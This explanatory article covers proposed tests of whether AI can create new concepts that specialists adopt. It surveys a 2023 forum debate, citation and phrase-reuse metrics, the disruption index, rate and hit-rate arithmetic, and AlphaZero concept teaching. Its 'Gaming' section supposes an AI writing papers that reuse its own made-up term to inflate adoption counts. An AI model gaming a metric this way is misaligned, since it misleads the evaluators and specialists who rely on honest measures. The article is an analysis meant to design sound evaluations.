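# Tests for whether AI can form new concepts as well as people can

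## What is a new concept, and why test AI for making one?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, producing systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write essays, software and mathematical proofs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Researchers disagree about exactly what would qualify as AGI and how to recognise it. The usual tests are exams and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The weakness of these tests is that a model that has read much of what people have written may do well by drawing on answers people have already worked out, or on similar ones.

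Some researchers therefore propose testing whether an AI goes beyond answering questions with existing ideas and creates new concepts, as people sometimes do. A *new concept*, in this sense, is an idea, not available before, that lets people state, explain or solve things they could not handle as well without it. Natural selection and opportunity cost were once new concepts. The *adoption test* judges an AI's concepts by whether, how widely and how often specialists adopt them. *Adoption* means that specialists use the concept in their own later work, which is more than praising or mentioning it.

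### The discussion of 2023

Much of the proposal was developed in the comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen posted as TsviBT on 8 July 2023 (TsviBT, 2023). He argued that AGI was not very likely to come very soon. He gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving within the next ten to fifteen years and put his median at about 2075, but warned that these numbers were little better than guesses. He used "AGI" to mean a system that changes the world as much as humanity has, and does so in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out.

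TsviBT thinks that a language model's concepts are partial and fixed. In his view, a model can combine them in new ways and draw some deductions from them, but they do not grow or adapt to fit a new context. When a person talks sensibly about category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the objects behind the words, and could recognise them in an unfamiliar setting or drop one of their properties and see what still holds. TsviBT thinks this inference fails for language models because their training favours whatever is quick, easy to score and plentiful in the data, while the signs of deep understanding tend to be slow and hard to score.

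That view is difficult to check. Adele Lopez, the first commenter to press the point, asked him to name something he expected models not to do soon, but that would make him expect AGI much sooner if a model did it within three years. He answered that a model would have to understand things deeply, which nobody could score. Lopez then suggested concrete candidates, including a model solving a mathematical problem by introducing a novel definition that people can interpret as a compelling and useful concept.

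TsviBT thought this was too easy. He replied that he could write a short program that prints definitions by filling in a template: a topological space in which any subset that has property P also has property Q. (A topological space is a set of points with a rule for which subsets count as "open". The rule captures nearness without any measure of distance.) Given a list of 100 properties, the program would print one definition for each ordered pair of different properties, or 100 × 99 = 9,900 definitions.

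The program prints worthless definitions in the same way as useful ones. If P is "finite" and Q is "compact", the class contains every topological space, because every finite subset of a space is compact. If P is "open" and Q is "empty", only the space with no points qualifies, because every space is an open subset of itself. But if P is "compact" and Q is "closed", the definition gives a class that topologists study, called KC spaces.

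TsviBT was willing to guess that some of the printed definitions would be novel and useful, but he was still unimpressed. Such definitions are very easy to generate. A longer form, "every subset with properties P and Q also has property R", yields 485,100 definitions from the same 100 properties. If twenty of the original 9,900 deserve a mathematician's attention, the *hit rate*, meaning the share of all proposed ideas that prove valuable, is about 0.2%. Under Lopez's criterion, the program would get credit for work done by whoever reads the list and finds the twenty.

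He said that he would, however, be impressed if a model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature, such as the one named after Carl Friedrich Gauss. Gaussian curvature at a point on a smooth surface is the amount the surface bends in the direction where it bends most, multiplied by the amount it bends in the direction where it bends least. On a sphere of radius r the product is 1/r² everywhere. On a cylinder it is zero, since a cylinder is straight along its length. Gauss proved that bending a surface without stretching it doesn't change this number, which explains why a sheet of paper can roll into a tube but can't wrap a ball without creasing, and why no flat map of the Earth can keep all its distances right. Mathematicians later extended the idea to spaces of more dimensions, and Einstein used it to describe gravity. The definition is about as short as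 anything on the printed list, but people have been able to do much more with it.

Ben Pace, another commenter, proposed a test based on whether a field adopts a concept rather than on a reader's opinion of it. He read the essay as implying that, for the next three years, language models would produce no novel and useful concept that was substantially adopted in any existing industry or research field. By "substantial" he meant something like use by more than 10% of the people in the field, or a widely cited paper. If a model did produce such a concept, he took the essay to imply that the danger was much closer than its author believed. The three years ended around the middle of 2026, and whether the forecast held depends largely on what counts as a concept and as adoption.

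TsviBT roughly agreed, and then raised the bar. He could imagine lame edge cases in which a model sort of helped somebody to find a concept. What would really move him was a model that, in a field short of concepts, made new ones about as good as a human scientist's and about as often. Pace's threshold needs one success, and one success can come from luck, or from a long printed list and a patient human reader. A steady rate is much harder to get that way, provided that somebody also counts the misses. (The bar as he stated it is silent about misses, and about who sifts the good ideas from the bad.)

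However, "a human scientist" is an unclear standard. Suppose each member of a field of 5,000 people introduced one concept over a career, and 10% of the others used it. Each concept would have 500 users, so the average member would be using 500 different concepts from living colleagues. Scientists don't use that many in any field, so the typical scientist's lifetime output of concepts that pass Pace's threshold must be far below one, and a model could match it by producing nothing. A meaningful test has to compare the model with the unusual scientists who do introduce such concepts, compare it with a whole field, or lower the threshold to concepts that a few dozen colleagues find useful.

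In the same exchange, Pace remarked that people might get new concepts out of a language model by inspecting its internal workings, in the style of Chris Olah, a researcher known for reverse-engineering neural networks. TsviBT thought this plausible, but he expected that such concepts would have taken far more data to form than people need for theirs, and that they would be "weirdly flat", unfit for many of the uses people have for human concepts. The bar excludes this route in any case, because the people who extracted the concept would get the credit for putting it into words.

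In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, again asked TsviBT for predictions that an outsider could judge. TsviBT gave a version of the same bar for mathematics: a model should come up, on its own, with many concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians. He also listed doing insightful science without help, and matching the performance of the models of the time with 300 times less training data. But he disliked the exercise, because developers train models on tasks that are short, clear and easy to check. The more exactly a critic specifies a feat, the more likely someone is to meet the wording through a shortcut and then accuse the critic of changing the criterion. His example was a small model that meets the data requirement because its developers trained it on the internal activity of a large one. Adoption is somewhat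 less open to such shortcuts than most criteria, because specialists take years to adopt an idea and no developer can wait that long for each training signal.

### Results, names and combinations

All of these criteria lean on the word "concept", and three cheaper things pass for one.

A new result is a statement that nobody had established before. Results can be enormously valuable, but novelty in a result is easy to come by: a computer that multiplies two random hundred-digit numbers will almost certainly state a truth that nobody has stated. The interesting cases are those in which an important formula exists and the concept is still missing. *How are scientific concepts birthed?*, a paper that tries to put Einstein's route to relativity into formal rules, works through one of them. In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz used a quantity that he called local time,

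t′ = t − ux/c²,

where t is ordinary time, u the speed of the moving observer, x the position along the line of motion and c the speed of light. Lorentz regarded it as an artificial coordinate with no physical meaning. It was useful because it helped him to account for stellar aberration, the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars that comes from the Earth's own motion.

Einstein took the same expression to be time. The paper follows the historian John Norton on how he could have reached this view. Putting local time into the equation for a wave of starlight makes the wave come out tilted. If local time were a fiction, the tilt should be one too, but astronomers can see it through a telescope, so local time must be at least partly real. Since local time depends on u, observers who move relative to one another have different times. This is a reconstruction of how Einstein might have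 reasoned, but the contrast with Lorentz holds even if he reasoned differently. The formula stayed the same, so anyone who judged by formulas alone would credit Lorentz with the concept. Einstein changed what the formula meant, and from then on physicists could say that two events which are simultaneous for one observer are not simultaneous for another.

*How are scientific concepts birthed?* complains that much work on AI for science looks for better answers within problems that people have already framed. Such a system can produce results for years without forming a new concept.

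Inventing a new name is even easier. A word for something people could already say lets them say it more briefly and perhaps helps them remember it. Sometimes a new word comes with a real concept, and people may then mistakenly credit the word instead of the concept.

People disagree most about new combinations of existing concepts. One example from the 2023 discussion uses two lists, one of things that are red and smaller than a microwave oven, and the other of things that are bigger than a microwave or not red. TsviBT guessed that a language model of the time, perhaps with careful prompting, would pick up the rule, put a new object on the right list, and infer that an object on the first list is red. He called that impressive, but not that impressive. The combination may well be new, but a person who has the concepts "red" and "smaller than a microwave" can already express it, and losing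 it would make no problem harder. Without the concept of curvature, however, the mapmaker, the geometer and the physicist would each have a separate puzzle and no reason to think the puzzles were related.

### Boden's distinctions

Margaret Boden, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote *The Creative Mind*, drew two distinctions that help sort these cases. One is between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new to history. A child who works out for herself that 3 + 5 must equal 5 + 3 has an idea that is new to her, though millions of people had it before. Adoption by specialists is a sign that an idea is new to history, since they do not need an idea they already have. But the child's discovery may be just as good as evidence about a mind, which is why some researchers withhold a known idea from an AI and see whether it can work the idea out by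 itself.

Boden's other distinction concerns how an idea comes about. *Transformational Creativity in Science*, by Schapiro, Black and Varshney, summarises the three kinds of creativity she distinguishes. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space" whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules. The red object smaller than a microwave is a combination. The program that prints definitions explores a space, which is small because the program can never leave its sentence form. The standard examples of transformation are relativity, non-Euclidean geometry, and the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred astronomy.

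Schapiro and colleagues express the idea of transformation mathematically. They represent each rule of a science as a dot, with an arrow to each rule it rests on. The arrows cannot form loops, and dots with no outgoing arrows are the axioms. Each dot's score is the number of dots that rest on it, directly or through other dots. The theorem is that the highest score always belongs to an axiom, as long as the science contains anything besides axioms. To see why, suppose a rule R rests on a rule U. Everything that rests on R also rests on U, and so does R itself, so U's score is at least one higher than R's. The score therefore rises with each arrow along a path, until the path ends at an axiom.

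In the main example, Newton's physics assumes absolute space and time and defines momentum as p = mv. Einstein's axioms are that the laws of physics keep the same form for observers in steady relative motion and that the speed of light, c, is constant. Under these axioms, the formula must be changed to p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²). At three fifths of the speed of light, the new value is a quarter larger than the old one. At the speed of a train, the difference is too small for any instrument to detect. Similarly, in geometry, the angles of a triangle are no longer guaranteed to add up to 180 degrees if Euclid's postulate about parallel lines is dropped.

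The score measures only how much rests on the changed axiom, not whether the change is a good one, so replacing the Earth at the centre of the universe with the Moon would score exactly as high as replacing it with the Sun. Schapiro and colleagues leave criteria for a good change to later work, and they note that their model explains why a discovery had such wide effects, not how its discoverer found it. A test that counted only transformations would also miss some new concepts. Gauss's curvature is clearly a new concept, though it overturned no axiom of the geometry in which he defined it. An adoption test can include concepts like this.

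### Angular momentum, and who had an idea first

TsviBT chose angular momentum as his example of a concept that was a "new thing under the sun". He imagined an experiment, which he expected to be very expensive. Researchers would remove everything to do with angular momentum from a training set, but leave in momentum and rotation, and train a model on what remained. They would then show the model some examples, give it time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. Correct answers would have surprised him in 2023.

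Angular momentum is a good example because it explains so much. For a body with momentum **p** at position **r**, measured from some chosen point, the angular momentum is **L** = **r** × **p**. The cross product, written ×, combines two arrows into a third that is perpendicular to both. Here its length is rp sin θ, where θ is the angle between **r** and **p**. **L** changes at the rate **r** × **F**, where **F** is the force on the body. If the force always points straight at the chosen point, as the Sun's pull on a planet does, this rate is zero and **L** stays constant. This is why a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. A skater spins faster as she pulls in her arms because the angular momentum summed over all the parts of her body is also conserved. Someone who knew about momentum and rotation but had never combined them in this way would have no reason to connect the planet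 with the skater.

In early 2025, about a year and a half after the original exchange, Nick Tarleton challenged the example. He imagined giving a near-future reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) several different problems involving angular momentum, when nothing in its training had covered the idea. He said he would be surprised if it failed to notice that **r** × **p** was a common and interesting quantity. He thought further problem sets could lead it to sums and integrals of that quantity, and eventually to something worth calling the ability to answer questions about angular momentum. He acknowledged that he had no real empirical basis for this.

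TsviBT replied that he would not be very surprised either if a model managed what Tarleton described, and that he now thought his own example was underspecified and confused. After looking briefly into the history, he was unsure exactly what the experimenters would have to delete. They would presumably have to delete every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum, but he did not know whether that should include the cross product. As far as he could tell, people had worked out angular momentum in great detail well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly.

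A model that has modern vector notation has two standard ways to multiply **r** by **p**, the dot product and the cross product, and the cross product is angular momentum. Without that notation, the model has three coordinates and three components of momentum, which make nine simple products, and angular momentum consists of three differences between them, such as xp_y − yp_x. Tarleton's wording included **r** × **p**, so it already contained a large part of the discovery. Whether an AI can reach angular momentum by itself therefore depends on what else the experimenters leave available to it. This is also true if they delete nothing and instead train the model only on text older than the idea.

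TsviBT argued that most concepts are big, have many parts, and are "smeared out" over intellectual history. Aristarchus of Samos put the Sun at the centre some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, and Lorentz had the formula for relative time before anyone had the concept. If it is often unclear which person had a concept first, it will also be unclear whether a machine did when people framed the problem, published the methods it used, and tidied up its output. Credit then has to go by contributions, so an informative account states what specialists could already do, what the AI added, and what others had to add before the idea was useful, rather than only that "an AI invented X".

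### The recombination objection

If every concept has such a long ancestry, perhaps nobody makes a concept from nothing, and a test for "new concepts" is a test for something that does not exist. Raemon, another commenter, made a moderate version of this argument in early 2025. He doubted that novel concepts were the thing to look for. He thought that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people can handle more complexity at a time, have better building blocks, and search more efficiently for the blocks that matter. Current models seemed to him to have basically all the tools of a moderately clever person, but not enough persistence on long tasks or enough of the habit of noticing when they are doing a fake or stupid version of the task. He saw no reason why a lot of varied training would not supply both.

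History largely supports Raemon's view that new concepts are made from existing parts. Even Boden's transformations start from existing parts, and denying the parallel postulate takes only the postulate and the word "not". But recombination in this broad sense covers both the Gaussian curvature of a surface and the red object smaller than a microwave, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Raemon anticipated the likely reply that efficient search is the important part and that nobody has a version of it that really works.

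The arithmetic supports that rejoinder. A hundred properties gave 9,900 definitions of one simple form. If a discovery takes eight steps, with only ten possible moves at each, there are a hundred million sequences, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* describes a small experiment with this kind of search. Its program had to find the eight steps from Lorentz's judgement that local time is artificial to Einstein's judgement that time is relative, and the paper compares three ways of searching over 150 runs. With hand-made constraints on where to look, a search guided by Bayesian statistics did best and plain enumeration did worst. Without the constraints, enumeration and the purely Bayesian search rarely succeeded even with a large budget, while a search that added a neural network to the Bayesian guidance needed far fewer attempts. The experiment is weak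 evidence about invention, because people chose both the permitted moves and the destination with hindsight. It is better evidence about choosing, because all the searches had the right pieces and most of the difference in success came from how they selected which ones to try.

Even if selection is the hard part, machines might still be able to learn it, and Raemon and TsviBT disagreed on this point. TsviBT rejected the premise that models have the tools of a moderately clever person, rather than using the rejoinder Raemon had offered him. He also thought it a mistake to look for the secret in what separates clever adults from other people. He guessed that very nearly all children have very nearly all of what matters, and thought adults fail to appreciate how much a child does in building up a world. Raemon treats concept-making as a skill that improves gradually with training, while TsviBT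 treats it as an ability that almost everyone has but only a few ever use in a way that a scientific field would notice.

The adoption test doesn't require settling whether forming a new concept is just combination plus good search. If it is, a model with good search will produce concepts that specialists use, at about the same rate as the people who make such concepts, while a model without good search will produce only lists of combinations.

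## How can adoption by experts be measured?

No database lists which specialists use which concepts, so people who study science with statistics look for signs of use, mostly in papers' reference lists and wording. Nobody designed these methods with AI in mind, and each one misses some uses and counts some things that aren't uses.

### Citations

The most obvious way to measure adoption is to count citations, because authors who use a concept ought to cite the paper that introduced it. Citations are easy to count in every field, but authors cite for many reasons. *Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2025) mentions a survey of 9,000 academics in 15 fields, in which more than half of the cited papers had only minor or very minor influence on the work that cited them. Some authors may not have read what they cite. The mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview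 *Terence Tao*, about a study that followed misprints through reference lists. If the same misprint appears in several papers, the authors have probably copied the reference from each other.

Citation counts also miss uses of a concept, and they are least reliable for the most successful concepts. For example, an engineer who uses gravity in a calculation doesn't cite Newton. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) describes a search of the full text of papers for ideas used without a citation, and concludes that foundational ideas are cited less often than they are used.

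### New words and phrases

Another approach is to look at what authors write instead of what they cite. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers took the titles and abstracts of about 75 million papers published between 1901 and 2023, found the first paper to use each new word or noun phrase, and counted the later papers that reused it. A paper's score for new words is

Σ (1 + uᵢ),

where uᵢ is the number of later papers that reuse its i-th new word. If a paper coins two words, and 3 papers reuse one while 100 reuse the other, it scores 4 + 101 = 105. The word "transistor", which first appeared in 1948, has turned up in 128,821 later papers.

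To check the method, they matched 584 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes with ordinary papers from the same journal, year and subfield. Reuse of new phrases separated the two groups better than any other measure they tried, including those based on citations. But for a quarter of the prizes, none of the prize-winning papers had introduced a new phrase. The text measures missed the papers behind the 2004 chemistry prize, which were on ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins to mark them for destruction.

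Tracking the reuse of new words detects a lot of adoption that citations miss. Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021), in *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, had earlier applied the same idea to American patents. Only 4.1% of the patents that reused a new keyword cited the patent that introduced it. Inventors introduced about a million new keywords after 1980. The median keyword reappeared in only two later patents, but the average was eight because a few spread very widely.

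This method counts names, so it gives a high score to an old idea with a catchy new name and no score to a new concept that keeps an old word, such as Einstein's "time". Specialists can partly correct for this by reading a random sample of the papers that reuse a term and judging whether the concept let their authors do anything they couldn't have done as well without it. A sample of 100 papers is enough to estimate the share of real uses to within about ten percentage points. This is slow, but it measures adoption better than any automatic count does.

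### Unusual combinations of journals

In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues proposed a way to score a paper's novelty on the day it appears. Take every pair of journals in the paper's reference list, and compare how often the literature cites the two together with how often it would do so by chance. The comparison gives each pair a score,

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation.

If papers have cited two journals together 20 times, and chance would produce 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair has a z-score of −3, which is unusual. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' z-scores, so it depends on the most unusual pairs in its reference list.

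This measures which earlier work a paper drew on, not whether anybody used the result. It isn't a good guide to important ideas either, since it failed to separate the Nobel papers from their matches in the comparison by Arts and colleagues. It would be an especially poor test for an AI, because a program that chose its references at random from all of science would look extremely novel, much as TsviBT's template program could print thousands of new definitions.

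### The disruption index

According to Bornmann and colleagues (2024), in *In search of innovative potential*, Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index for patents in 2017, and Wu and colleagues carried it over to papers in 2019. The idea behind it is that when a work replaces what came before, later authors cite the work and stop citing its sources. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the work, b the number that cite both the work and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. Then

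D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

The index runs from −1 to +1. If 30 later papers cite only the work, 10 cite it together with its sources, and 60 cite only the sources, then D = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. The last count, c, can be much larger than the other two when a source is famous. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) describes a variant that leaves c out of the denominator, which in this example gives 20/40 = 0.5.

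D is a poor measure of adoption because it doesn't depend on how many people use the work. A paper with a single citation scores the maximum of 1 if nobody cites its sources afterwards. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) points out that a positive score doesn't require a paper to be influential in any meaningful sense. A paper scores below zero if 3,000 authors use its concept but nearly all of them also cite the older work it extends. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) argues that D captures relative innovation, as when light bulbs replaced candles, but a concept can be very useful without replacing anything.

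The main published criticism is about missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, then b and c are both zero, and D = a/a = 1 as soon as anyone cites it. This mattered because Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk had used the index in 2023 to argue that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% of the papers with the maximum score in one database, and 78% of the patents with that score in another, had no recorded references. Most of the original documents did have references. It attributes the decline to a fall in the share of these faulty entries.

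*Nature* published a version of the criticism on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. They reran the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and reported that the decline remained. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they estimated that the decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. A separate objection, in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), is that reference lists have grown longer, which pushes D towards zero and makes scores from different years hard to compare.

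Who is right about the decline matters less for testing an AI. Some bad records might not matter much in an average over millions of papers, but a test of one AI's concepts would score only a handful, and a paper with a short or garbled reference list could look revolutionary. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) sensibly scores only papers with at least one reference and one citation, and ranks each paper against others from the same year. Even with these precautions, the score measures displacement rather than adoption.

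### Papers that use AI

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) applied measures of this sort to 1,127,716 papers published between 2004 and 2024. In 697,551 of them, the researchers had used AI as part of their method. A biologist who runs an image-recognition program on photographs of cells would count. The study doesn't measure whether an AI had the idea, and it can't detect researchers who used a chatbot to write or brainstorm.

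Papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of journals. They were also 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that at least one other paper reused, and 9.6 points more likely to be in the top tenth for citations over ten years. These figures adjust for field, year, team size and some other differences. Without these adjustments, the AI papers were slightly less likely to introduce a reused phrase (20.6% against 22.4%).

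The largest effect, on unusual combinations, is the least impressive, because someone who applies computer vision to cell biology has to cite both literatures and so produces an unusual combination automatically. Ding and colleagues concede that this may explain much of the effect. More interestingly, papers that applied an existing AI model without changing it gained 19.1 points on unusual combinations but only 2.3 on new phrases, while papers that adapted a model to their problem gained 12.0 and 10.2. Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers have to develop new constructs and vocabulary when they rebuild a model for their own field. That seems plausible, but the teams who can rebuild a model may also be the ones who would have introduced new ideas anyway.

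They also built a combined score for creativity by averaging a paper's percentile ranks for novelty and citations, and called the top tenth highly creative. Papers that used AI were more likely to qualify by 4.9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the version of the score. (The abstract gives a range of 5.5 to 10.2.) Because the score is an average, a high rank on one measure can make up for a lower rank on the other. If the two ranks were unrelated, the cutoff would be about 78, so a paper at the 99th percentile for citations would qualify with a novelty rank of only 57. The study is good evidence that AI methods go together with well-cited work that crosses fields, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI can form a concept.

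### What industry offers

Patents are industry's closest equivalent to scientific papers. The law requires inventors to describe their inventions fully, so the text shows what ideas they use. "FinFET", a transistor design that fits more transistors on a chip, is a term that reappeared in 3,238 later patents. Arts, Hou and Gomez compared 259 patents behind major awards with the most similar patents filed in the same year. The reuse of new keyword pairs was the best single measure for distinguishing the two groups. A statistical model built around this measure identified 76% of the award patents, and 74% of the patents it selected were award patents, compared with 50% for guessing.

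Patents can also show industry taking up ideas from science. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, traces these ideas through the wording of patents rather than their citations, because the citations mainly serve to mark out a patent's legal scope. But a patented invention may never be used in a product.

Technical standards, the specifications that firms follow so that their products work together, are closer to real use. But if a concept is written into a standard, every firm that complies has to use it, even if its engineers think it's a bad idea, so compliance overstates how useful people find the concept. Tao gave a similar example in his conversation with Patel. Counting in base ten is very useful, but ten isn't special, and we keep it largely because everyone else uses it.

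The most direct method is to ask practitioners what they use or watch them work. A survey might ask 500 randomly chosen engineers which methods they used on their last project. It would reach people who never publish or patent anything and give the share of the field that uses a concept, which is what Ben Pace's 10% threshold requires. Citation counts don't give this share, because one person can write many of the papers that cite a concept.

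### Count, rate and hit rate

Even with a perfect measure of adoption, it would be unclear how to compare an AI with people. Imagine a field of 2,000 researchers who, in five years, produce 40 concepts that at least 10% of them use. That makes

40 / (2,000 × 5) = 0.004 adopted concepts per researcher per year,

or one for every 250 years of a researcher's work. Now suppose that an AI produces one such concept in the same five years. Its rate is 0.2 per year, which is 50 times the average researcher's.

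This sounds superhuman, but it depends on the comparison. Suppose that the most productive person in the field introduced three of the 40 concepts.

| Human comparison | Adopted concepts per year | The AI's rate, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 0.004 | 50 times as high |
| Most productive researcher | 0.6 | one third |
| Whole field | 8 | one fortieth |

It's also unclear what counts as one AI. If the developer ran 1,000 copies of the model for the whole period, each copy produced 0.0002 adopted concepts per year, a twentieth of the average researcher's rate. The same AI can therefore be rated far above human level, well below it, or somewhere in between, depending on how many copies count as one AI. Anyone who calls it "human-level" has to specify which human they are comparing it with and how much computing the AI used.

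One success is very weak evidence about a rate. If adopted concepts arrive independently and at a steady average pace, one in five years is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.005 to 1.1 per year. The AI could be anywhere from barely better than the average researcher to nearly 280 times better. The single success does show that the system, together with whoever helped it, can produce an adopted concept at least once.

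Neither the count nor the rate includes failures. Suppose people had to sift through 10,000 proposals from the AI to find its one success, a hit rate of 0.01%. If each researcher put forward two candidate concepts a year, the field made 20,000 proposals and had 40 successes, a hit rate of 0.2%. The researchers are then 20 times better than the AI at choosing which of their ideas to put forward, although the AI produces successes at 50 times their rate.

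An AI with a low hit rate can still be useful. If an expert needs one hour to accept or reject a proposal, sifting all 10,000 to find one that is adopted takes about five and a half years of full-time work (at 1,800 hours a year). An average researcher would produce only 0.02 adopted concepts in that time, so the AI saves the field a lot of work. If each proposal takes about 45 hours, sifting them takes 250 years of work, which is what the field already needs to produce one adopted concept. The break-even point is actually below 45 hours, since researchers also get other things done in those 250 years. The value of an AI that makes many proposals, few of them good, therefore depends on how quickly experts can recognise a good idea, and whether they can do so at all.

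A developer can easily raise its hit rate by proposing less, for example by publishing only the safest of 10,000 ideas and claiming 100%. To prevent this, somebody has to record every proposal before anyone knows which ones will succeed. Tao described the same problem to Patel when discussing AI's attempts at open mathematical problems. He said the successes look amazing on social media, but systematic studies found that the AI tools of the time solved any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. That figure is already dated, since the models Patel mentioned as current were Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. Tao wanted standard sets of problems so that the public wouldn't have to rely on companies that announce only their successes.

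### Delay

An adoption test with a five-year window would have missed what made Johannes Kepler's third law so valuable. Kepler published the law in 1619, stating that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. It was an aside in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets, it rested on six data points, and Kepler had no explanation for it. The explanation came with Newton's *Principia* in 1687.

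Early enthusiasm can mislead too. Tao compared Kepler with Johann Bode, a later astronomer who also fitted a simple pattern to the distances of the planets. Uranus and then Ceres were discovered where Bode's pattern predicted, and people became very excited. Then Neptune was found far from its predicted distance. A count of believers just before that might have made the pattern look like a great success.

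Judging by accuracy instead of popularity wouldn't solve this problem. As Tao noted, Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted the positions of the planets less well, and only Kepler's ellipses made the Sun-centred theory more accurate. Tao said the real criterion was the test of time, and doubted that anyone could grade an achievement objectively without knowing its past and its future.

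For most purposes, a fair comparison doesn't have to wait that long, because it can compare the AI's concepts with human concepts of the same age. If half of all successful concepts take more than eight years to reach 10% of a field, a five-year test will miss more than half of the good human concepts too. The comparison is still fair if specialists are equally slow to accept both kinds, but they may not be. Some will distrust an idea because it came from a machine, while others will try it for the same reason. Some papers, called "sleeping beauties", go unnoticed for decades, and the only way to measure their adoption is to keep counting for that long.

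### Fame and persuasion

An account from the University of Chicago lists some biases in citation: authors favour themselves, powerful colleagues, prestigious institutions and work that others already cite. An AI company with a press office would benefit from most of these biases. The account also describes a statistical model that tracks words and phrases through the literature and allows for the author's identity, affiliation and journal. This should remove some of the advantage of a famous name.

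Good writing also helps a concept get adopted. Tao said that Darwin wrote in plain English and had a compelling vision, while Newton wrote in Latin and kept some of his best insights from his rivals. Newton's work spread widely only a couple of decades later, after other scientists had explained it more simply. A concept is useless if nobody understands it, so the test should give some credit for good writing. But an AI that writes more persuasively than people could get mediocre ideas adopted.

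An experiment could measure adoption without the influence of a concept's source or presentation. An editor would rewrite human and AI concepts in the same style and remove the authors' names. The organisers would then send them to randomly chosen research groups that had agreed not to be told the source, and check two years later which concepts the groups were using. This would be expensive, and it would only work for ideas that people can try out in two years.

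### Gaming

Once a developer's reputation depends on adoption, the developer has a reason to fake it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Some existing measures would be very easy to manipulate. Ding and colleagues count a new phrase if one other paper reuses it, so an AI could qualify by writing two papers about the same made-up term, and could get a high reuse score by writing a thousand. According to Tao, many journals already report very large numbers of AI-generated submissions.

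Organisers can make the measure harder to game by fixing it in advance, ignoring reuse by anyone the developer employs or funds, and counting independent research groups instead of papers. Reading a random sample of the uses would catch most of the empty ones. A determined company could still give grants and free computing to researchers who favour its concepts, and no formula will detect that reliably.

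### Credit and machine readers

People and AI systems increasingly produce ideas together. Tao described mathematicians who get a possible proof strategy from one AI tool, while someone else uses another tool to criticise it, rewrite it or check it numerically. If specialists adopt a concept produced this way, that shows the concept is good but not who made it.

To help divide credit between the AI and the researchers, the organisers in the imagined field could store all 10,000 proposals with the prompts that led to them, and have the AI name its ten best before any person sees the list. The AI deserves credit for choosing the successful concept if it is among those ten, but a researcher who found it among the other 9,990 deserves much of the credit. A comparison group of researchers of similar ability could work on the same questions for the same time without the AI, or with an older one.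 Comparing the two groups' results would show what the people contributed to the rest of the process.

A concept's reuse count may also include use by AI systems. If an AI introduces a term, other AI systems may read the paper and then use the term in articles they help people write. The count would rise even if no specialist ever decided that the concept was worth having. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the published record doesn't systematically show where researchers used AI for writing or for ideas, so it won't reveal this kind of reuse. Agreement between copies of one model is also weak evidence of a concept's value, because the copies are likely to share preferences and blind spots.

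Evaluators could at least count uses by people, by related models and by models from other developers separately, wherever authors disclose them. A better check is whether the concept helps specialists solve problems. Evaluators could give it to a random half of a group of specialists and compare how many problems each half solves. The same experiment works with AI systems, and it might reveal a concept that improves their results but that no person can follow. Such a concept could be extremely valuable, but it wouldn't pass the adoption test until people could use it themselves.

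## Have experts learned concepts from game-playing and design programs?

Some of the best evidence on whether people can learn ideas from a machine comes from programs that do one narrow thing, such as playing chess or Go or designing optics experiments. None of these programs can explain itself in words, but in each field there are records of what specialists learned from them.

### Chess: teaching grandmasters

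Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that chess players lack, then tried to teach some of these ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search explores possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present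 in the position.

To find such weights, they took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger than the other on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. An idea that separates two such strong players is unlikely to be elementary. In each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it had considered and rejected, and required that

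v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

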